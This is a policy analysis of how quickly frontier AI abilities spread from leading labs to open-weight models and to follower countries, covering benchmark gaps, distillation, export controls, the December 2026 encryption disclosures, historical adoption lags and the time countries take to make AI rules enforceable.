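Stanford's AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Top models were rated around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

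The percentage depends on where the rating scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, even though no votes had changed. Expressing the lead in months would require finding the date when the best American model had the rating that the best Chinese model has now.

### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests because anyone can study the questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI also thinks that developers of open models tune harder for public tests, and that its own four-month estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

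The choice of tests can also affect how close a model appears to the frontier. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these results may overstate how close it was to catching up.

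None of these studies can count models that the leading companies have not released, so a lag measured from public release leaves out the months when only the developer had the ability.

A six-month lag is also weak evidence of how long open developers would take to match a sudden jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking skill since AISI began testing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, so it was still unknown when AISI tested it how long open developers would need to match the jump itself.

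The measured gap can also be longer than the real one. Testers usually examine a model soon after release, but users can keep improving an open model for months with extra training and better tools. Many uses, including harmful ones, also don't need the strongest model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

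Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They did not think this was true of DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025.

Hardware adds a further delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, just loading the model takes 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. A company or university can rent that many, but few households can. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer reach frontier performance within about a year.

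### What shortens the gap

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and developers find better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this: an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of ability, and a "performance effect", which lets the richest developers use the same savings to reach a higher one. The leaders can stay ahead for as long as they keep spending, but others can afford to match each ability a little later. For a rule about one dangerous ability, the access effect matters more than who is in the lead.

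Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods alone had halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $200 million today would cost $25 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

Epoch AI estimates in its table that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower than GPT-5.

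Developers that follow published methods can avoid failed experiments. OpenAI showed o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 but did not publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with a paper describing its training that other developers could follow. Moonshot similarly based the design of Kimi K2, released in 2025, on one that DeepSeek had published.

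Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than working out independently how to get answers that good. The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between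 American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, the gap would widen once American companies learned to detect and block distillation. If the other two are right, blocking it would change little, because cheaper training and published methods would still help the followers. Either way, distillation can't remove the gap, because nobody outside the company can query a model before its release.

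### What lengthens the gap

Few countries have enough AI chips to train a frontier model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data set of AI supercomputers, China had about 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Most of those other countries can download a strong open model and run it for some users, but they couldn't train its successor.

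The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. These controls slow Chinese developers, and so slow the open-weight models that the rest of the world downloads from them. They also give Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the Trump administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's chips in 2025 for that reason.

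Allies have no assured supply either. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026. The EU's most senior digital official asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but returned without it.

That same month, the United States applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off access to both models for every customer, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need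 a way to check their users' nationality.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers had access again from 1 July.

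Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. In his view, the administration was reacting hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and export controls were the only tool it had. But for 19 days, governments and firms abroad lost a service they had been using and could not restore it. A foreign government can therefore cut off access to a closed model after a country has started using it.

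Companies also hold back abilities themselves. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret networks, also reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Constantin (2026) relays this from an Axios report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*.

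### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The flaws do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

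According to Constantin, the companies began private talks with the NSA and CAISI in the summer. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work.

The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

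Britain knew more about the discovery than most countries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to identify the algorithms, which suggests that he knew them, and referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

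A government outside such channels could learn that a weakness existed and that a remedy was available, but not which of its own systems were exposed or how hard the attack would be to repeat. It also couldn't check the assurance that there was no immediate threat. Even within the United States, experts who could have explained the findings were not speaking, which Soghoian (2026) criticises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. European experts fear dependence on American intelligence, according to UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an article in Politico.

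Such a government did not need the details to protect its own networks, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. But a legislature deciding whether AI companies may search for such flaws, or whom they must tell, would have needed much more information, and would have had to rely on what two companies and one foreign government chose to publish.

The secrecy also makes it unclear when to start counting the lag. If the models that made the discovery were ready between June and August 2026, and open models took four to eight months to match them, anyone could download the same ability between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer, because nobody can distil an unreleased model and an actual attack may need a great deal of computing. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of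 2027. Britain kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." She argues that stopping the spread for good would take ever more intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. She says governments should expect the ability to spread and use the buffer to prepare, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

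The measured gaps suggest that open-weight models catch up with a closed model roughly four to ten months after its release. For hacking, AISI's figures imply that the gap has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7, and AISI warned that defenders therefore have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for a later model makes a steady decline less certain. In an August open letter described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories sell security products and may benefit from such warnings, but AISI's tests also suggest that defenders have only months.

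A few months are enough to install updates, replace the weakest systems and issue emergency guidance, but rarely enough to pass a law and staff a body to enforce it. A government can therefore use the buffer for measures that its existing powers allow. Some repairs also shorten the time available. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before it reaches users, and GLM-5.3 could work out the attack from the fix, so that buffer lasted only until the next update.

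Toner's buffer starts when an ability first appears, which may be long before release. Holding a model back lengthens the buffer, but only those who know about the ability can use the extra time. If the encryption talks began in June, the American government had about six months' notice before the public announcement. If an ability takes ten months to spread and other governments hear of it after six, they have four months left.

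Access to the strongest models also matters during those months, because defenders can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. When OpenAI limits such abilities to trusted testers, a hospital or water company abroad benefits only if it, or a firm that protects it, is one of those testers. During the 19 days of the June order, no foreign defender could use Anthropic's two strongest models.

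## Which lag to expect for frontier AI

Generative AI is too new for Comin and Hobijn's equation, so a government that has to plan now must use a lag from older technologies. The date it calculates depends mostly on which technologies it picks.

### Technology matters more than country

WIPO attributes 58% of the variation in lags to technology and 28% to country. These shares overlap because the sample has different technologies for different countries. Together, technology and country account for 72% of the variation: 44 points from technology alone, 14 from country alone, and 14 that could belong to either. Neither explains the remaining 28%.

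These shares are easier to use when converted to errors in years. The squared differences between the lags and their average add up to about 1,594,600. Dividing by the 1,275 estimates and taking the square root gives 35 years, the typical error for a forecaster who knows only the overall average. The other rows come from the same calculation on the variation that remains unexplained.

| What the forecaster knows | Typical error (years) |
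|---|---|
| Only the overall average of 41 years | 35 |
| The country's average | 30 |
| The technology's average | 23 |
| Both | 19 |

Knowing whether the country is Kenya or Portugal reduces the error in a predicted lag by only five years. Officials in both countries should therefore start by asking what kind of technology AI is. The errors are also much smaller for recent technologies. The standard deviation of lags was 61 years for steam and motor ships but 4 years for the internet.

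### Extending the trend

Lags have shortened for two centuries, so the simplest forecast assumes that they will go on doing so. WIPO fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the lags:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

Each later year of invention shortens the lag by about 1.1%, which halves it roughly every 62 years. For an invention of 2022, the year of ChatGPT:

- ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108
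- lag = e^2.108 ≈ 8.2 years

WIPO also fitted a line to technologies invented after 1990 alone. It is much steeper, and halves the lag about every 12 years:

- ln(lag) = 11.96 − 0.0570 × 202 = 0.446
- lag = e^0.446 ≈ 1.6 years

Suppose a rule takes 5 years to build. With the longer lag, the window is 8.2 − 5 = 3.2 years, so a government could have waited until early 2026 to start. With the shorter lag, the window is 1.6 − 5 = −3.4 years, so work had to start in mid-2019.

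There is very little evidence for the shorter figure. The line after 1990 is based on 90 lags, but they come from only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, so it is in effect a line through three points, extended 13 years past the last. Even for those three the fit is poor, with lags of 9, 5 and 3 years on the line against measured averages of 8, 7 and 2. WIPO had 98 estimates for these networks, and the other eight were probably left out because they were zero or negative and so have no logarithm. If so, the line excludes the fastest adopters. All three lags are also for network coverage rather than use.

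The line for all technologies is based on far more data, but it averages over technologies that spread in different ways. The next table compares the lag from this line with the average lag WIPO measured.

| Technology | Invention | Lag from the line (years) | Measured average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 18 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
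| Wind power | 1978 | 13 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |
| 4G | 2009 | 10 | 2 |

The line greatly underestimates the lag for energy technologies, which need new equipment and often a stronger grid, and overestimates it for the internet and 4G, which could use existing networks. Chatbots are more like the internet and 4G. The 8-year forecast for first use is already wrong, since it would put ChatGPT's arrival in the average country in early 2031.

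WIPO's separate lines for rich and developing countries go wrong in another way. For an invention of 2022 they give:

- rich countries: e^(3.673 − 0.00678 × 202) ≈ 10.0 years
- developing countries: e^(4.538 − 0.0122 × 202) ≈ 8.0 years

The trend lines imply that developing countries would get new technologies two years before rich ones. The lines cross for inventions of about 1980 and give the wrong order from then on. Lags in developing countries fell faster because they started out longer, but a straight line keeps falling at the same rate even as the gap closes. Comin and Mestieri's older estimates, which use the same method on a slightly different sample, give lags of about 8 years for Western countries and 9 for the rest. Since such a small change in the sample reverses the order, these lines are too unreliable to forecast the gap between rich and poor countries.

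The method also fails with another invention date. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. With that as the invention date, the steeper line gives a lag of 2.1 years, so generative AI would have reached the average country in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed.

### The case for decades

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that AI would transform economies and societies slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in the commentary *Lab vs. Life*). They still expect its effects to be profound, and compare it to electricity.

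Their argument divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each and lists things that slow them down:

1. Researchers develop methods, such as language models. They tend to crowd into the same few ideas.
2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. A model that can do a task on a test may still not do it reliably enough to sell.
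3. Early users adopt the products, for example to write simple apps. People need time to learn, and dangerous uses need caution.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt. Factories had to do this for electric motors, which took about forty years to raise American productivity sharply.

Better models speed up the first stage and perhaps the second. They do little for a hospital that must renegotiate its insurance, or for a ministry that must amend a law before software can take a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment although everyone can see the drawbacks.

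They also object to the usual evidence for fast adoption. Giving hundreds of millions of people access to a product is deployment, they argue, while diffusion also depends on how long people use it and what for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

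Some of these examples look weaker now. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT took a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggested that everyone curious about it had already signed up. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Few people used reasoning models until GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say raised use dramatically. One product release removed what had looked like a slow human learning curve. Their case is stronger on the changes that organisations and legislatures have to make, because a software update can't make those.

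The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives another reason for countries to differ. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's gains from a general-purpose technology depend on its diffusion capacity, or ability to spread the technology through the whole economy. That capacity comes more from having many ordinary engineers and technicians, and from links between universities and firms, than from a few brilliant laboratories. On his account, the United States overtook Britain around 1900 because it trained many mechanical engineers who could spread machine tools across industries, although Germany led in science and in newer sectors such as chemicals. In separate work, Ding used a global innovation index to rank China about 14th for producing innovations but only 47th for spreading them. If he is right, a country that downloads the best open-weight model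 within months may still take decades to benefit from it.

The historical record supports this for poorer countries. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags converged over two centuries while the intensity of use diverged. For each year later that a technology was invented, lags fell by 0.76% in Western countries and 1.06% elsewhere, but non-Western countries' intensity of use, relative to Western countries, also fell, by 0.50%. This gap in use widened in all seven of their alternative estimates, at rates from 0.37% to 0.89%. They calculated that differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The late arrival of technologies caused much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and low use after arrival caused much of it in the twentieth.

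Extending these trends to 2022 shows how much is at stake in the choice of data:

| Trend | Intensity of use outside rich countries, as a share of the rich-country level |
|---|---|
| Comin and Mestieri, all technologies | 20% |
| WIPO, inventions before 1990 | 29% |
| WIPO, inventions after 1990 | 151% |

The last figure comes from the same three mobile networks as before, and no serious forecaster would expect poor countries to use AI 50% more than rich ones once income is taken into account. The first two figures are plausible enough to serve as a warning. A government in a poor country that plans only for a late arrival may find that AI arrives on time but most of its firms hardly use it.

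### The case for months

Existing networks are the most obvious reason to expect faster spread. Fink and colleagues point out that a smartphone app doesn't need anyone to build roads, railways or power stations first. An AI company can add a customer in a country where it has no staff. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and "probably made diffusion slightly faster".

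AI could also do the adapting itself. Factory owners who bought electric motors had to wait for engineers to redesign their factories around them. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on a computer, can write the code that links it to a firm's old software, convert the records and draft instructions for staff. If agents do this well, adaptation, historically the slowest stage in the spread of general-purpose technologies, would get shorter each time the models improve.

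The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this furthest in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), where he calls slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argues that firms hire people all the time, although a new employee takes months to become useful and a bad one is hard to spot in advance. An AI with the abilities of a good employee would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, share what it learned with its other copies, and come already vetted, since every copy is the same. Patel concludes that if firms aren't buying much AI labour, the models aren't good enough yet. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could join an economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do.

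The comparison with immigrants also shows a weakness in the argument. A foreign surgeon with every necessary skill may still wait years for a licence because of law and liability. These would also delay an equally skilled AI, probably for longer.

Patel's claim of a short lag applies only once models can learn on the job as people do. In December 2025 he thought they lacked this ability and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. For a government, this means that the slow years come before release, when there is nothing to observe, and that the period between release and mass use may be very short.

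Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast". Large companies were adopting Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, many months later than start-ups, even though any developer can install it easily. Their lawyers had to approve it, security staff had to test it, and managers had to explain the cost to the people below them. Amodei said the model can rewrite old software that hinders adoption, but somebody still has to tell it to.

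Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel prizewinners across many fields, within about one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or as many as five. He runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has reason to predict fast adoption. But he was also explaining why the company had not bought more computing power. He said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for a trillion dollars of revenue in 2027 and the growth came a year late. He was risking his company's money on the possibility of a delay, so his caution about timing is more credible than his optimism.

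Published replies disagree on how much a delay would matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of future work leaves out superintelligent AI, which they consider incoherent. Someone who thinks such AI is possible can accept everything they say about today's tools and still expect a sudden change later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* argues that slow diffusion adds some years but leads to the same outcome. That is a fair answer to people who use diffusion to dismiss AI altogether, but for a government that has to write a law, a few extra years may make the difference between a positive window and a negative one.

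### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for the fast case. According to Amodei, it rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and he guessed that growth would slow in 2026. The quarterly figures show both the growth and the slowdown.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | |
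| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

The 2026 figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a page for investors that draws on the company's securities filing, and the 2025 figure comes from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Year-on-year growth was at least 14-fold in the second quarter (Fortune, 2026) and about 12-fold in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would rise less than fivefold in a year (1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7), so growth has slowed, though very few companies of this size have ever grown so fast. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, forecasts of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI had consistently been too low.

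Patel had argued that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times smaller than knowledge workers' total wages, which run to tens of trillions of dollars a year, because the models weren't capable enough. By the end of October 2026, Sacra estimated Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion, only a few hundred times smaller than those wages. Firms bought much more as the models improved, which fits Patel's explanation better than the idea that human habits determine how fast AI spreads.

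One company's worldwide revenue is poor evidence of adoption in follower countries, because a few thousand firms with large software teams could account for much of its growth. A country where many people use a free chatbot may also contribute almost nothing to the total.

The models did improve a lot. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Freelance projects suit AI well because the client supplies a written brief and wants a finished file. The worker doesn't have to learn how the client's organisation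 runs, which is the ability Patel found missing. The index therefore shows how quickly AI could take over work that firms already send out, but is much weaker evidence about work done inside them.

Productivity statistics look ordinary by comparison. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts this, but it is also consistent with the fast view, since even $80 billion a year is only about a quarter of one percent of an economy of some $30 trillion. If every customer were American and gained twice what it paid, output would rise by about half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from normal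 changes. The figure rules out an economic transformation by late 2026 in the country that leads the technology, but it doesn't show whether one is two or twenty years away.

Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

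In 2025, Polish and Bulgarian firms were about two years behind the EU average in using AI. Eurostat found that 8.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The 2025 share was about 8.5% in Poland and Bulgaria, and 42% in Denmark. The survey counts older kinds of AI as well as chatbots, and it records only whether a firm uses any. The EU's single market, common rules and good networks help technology spread, so the lag is probably longer for a low-income country.

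The case for slow adoption could fail if AI learns to improve itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. It seemed distant in 2025, when Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. By February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Narayanan and Kapoor would still say that faster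 research doesn't help a court or a hospital adopt AI, but it brings stronger models sooner, and those may do more of the work of adapting.

### Low, middle and high estimates

A single lag for AI would mislead because the evidence differs so much between the meanings of arrival. The table gives estimates for a typical follower country. These are judgements, and the low and high figures are values a careful planner shouldn't rule out, not statistical limits. "Widespread use" has two rows because people can adopt a chatbot long before their employers change how they work.

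| Arrival | Low | Middle | High | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Days | Days | 2 years | ChatGPT's first week; the high figure is for countries that suppliers exclude |
| Widespread use: half of working-age people | 3 years | 12 years | 18 years | The Emirates; current growth in the Global South; mobile phones |
| Widespread use: most firms have reorganised their work | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years | Amodei's outer limit; personal computers; electric motors |
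| Running a model of a given ability | 4 months | 8 months | 2 years | Measured gaps between open and closed models; the high figure allows for open developers falling behind or no longer publishing |
| Building a model of a given ability | 1 year | 4 years | 12 years | Falling training costs, at different speeds |

The lags for first use, running and building start when a particular model is released. The lag for half the population starts with the release of ChatGPT, and the lag for firms starts with the release of the first model good enough to do much of their work.

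The high figure for first use is roughly the time between the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's free chatbot, which became popular in excluded countries such as Cuba and Belarus.

The middle figure for half the population is halfway between two projections from Microsoft's estimates for the Global South, where the share of AI users rose from 13.1% to 16.2% in about 13 months. The share would reach 50% about 9 years after ChatGPT's release if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, and about 15 years after if it kept adding the same number of percentage points each year. The low figure is the time the United Arab Emirates needed, rounded up. The high figure is the longest that Brazil, India or Kenya took to reach one mobile subscription for every two people.

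The estimate for reorganised work is the least certain, with a range of 5 to 40 years. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 14 years later. A follower country would normally take longer than the United States, but AI agents may shorten the lag by doing some of the reorganising, and there is no good way yet to tell which effect is larger.

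Suppose that building a model with a given ability costs $200 million today and that a national laboratory or large university can afford about $3 million. The cost must halve six times before they can build one. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone halve the cost every eight months. At that rate the wait is 4 years, but if costs halve only every two years, it is 12. A follower country with its own chip supply and rich companies, such as South Korea, can spend far more and may need only a year.

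These lags also do not recur with each new model, because a country has to get its people online and used to chatbots only once. If 40% of working-age people already use a chatbot and its developer replaces the underlying model overnight, those people all have access to the new model's abilities the next morning. A country can therefore take twelve years to reach widespread use and from then on face each new model at full scale on the day of its release.

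## How long a country takes to put AI rules in force

Governments rarely publish the day they decide to make a rule, so the build times below start at the first formal proposal, usually a bill, and are therefore a little too short. For example, the European Commission described the AI law it wanted in a February 2020 white paper, 14 months before it formally proposed the law.

A law can be in force long before anyone can enforce it, so the end date in the table is the first day on which a body could penalise a company for breaking the rule. South Africa's law covers personal data and is included for comparison.

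| Rule | Proposed | Passed or signed | Enforceable from | Build time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (planned) | 6.6 |
| EU AI Act, AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 (planned) | 7.3 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | December 2024 | January 2027 at the earliest | 6.5 |
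| Vietnam, AI law, new systems | About September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 0.5 |
| Vietnam, AI law, systems already in use | About September 2025 | December 2025 | March or September 2027 | 1.5–2 |
| Brazil, AI bill | May 2023 | Not passed by August 2026 | – | More than 3.3 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 |
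| Illinois, SB 315 | 2025 or 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Under 2 |
| South Africa, data protection act | August 2009 | November 2013 | July 2021 | 11.9 |

### The European Union

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on practices such as unfairly scoring people applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce either set of rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

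The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT came out. Enforcement began 3 years and 8 months after ChatGPT's release. That interval is a better guide than 5.3 years to how fast a government can respond when a suitable bill is already before its parliament.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI used in areas such as hiring, education and border control, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and its rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Companies were supposed to use the standards to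 show that they complied, and the Commission had originally asked for them by April 2025.

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the postponement of the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money to meet the original deadline.

The same amendment shows how quickly the EU can add to a law it already has. The Commission proposed the bill in November 2025. After the Grok scandal of January 2026, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than eleven months after the scandal.

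### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

South Korea's build time is 6.5 years counted from its first AI bill, or about 2.7 years counted from the start of the National Assembly that passed the law. The OECD (2026), which keeps a database of AI policies, dates the first bill to July 2020. Nine AI bills lapsed in May 2024, when the previous Assembly's four-year term ended (Legal 500, *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*). The next Assembly merged 19 new bills and passed the result on 26 December 2024.

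The Korean law came into force on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to investigate or fine anyone under it for at least a year (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The ministry in charge wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Companies were still confused ten months later. 김 (2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*) reported a lawyer's complaint that the act doesn't make clear who must do what, and has no procedure for settling blame and compensating victims when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own.

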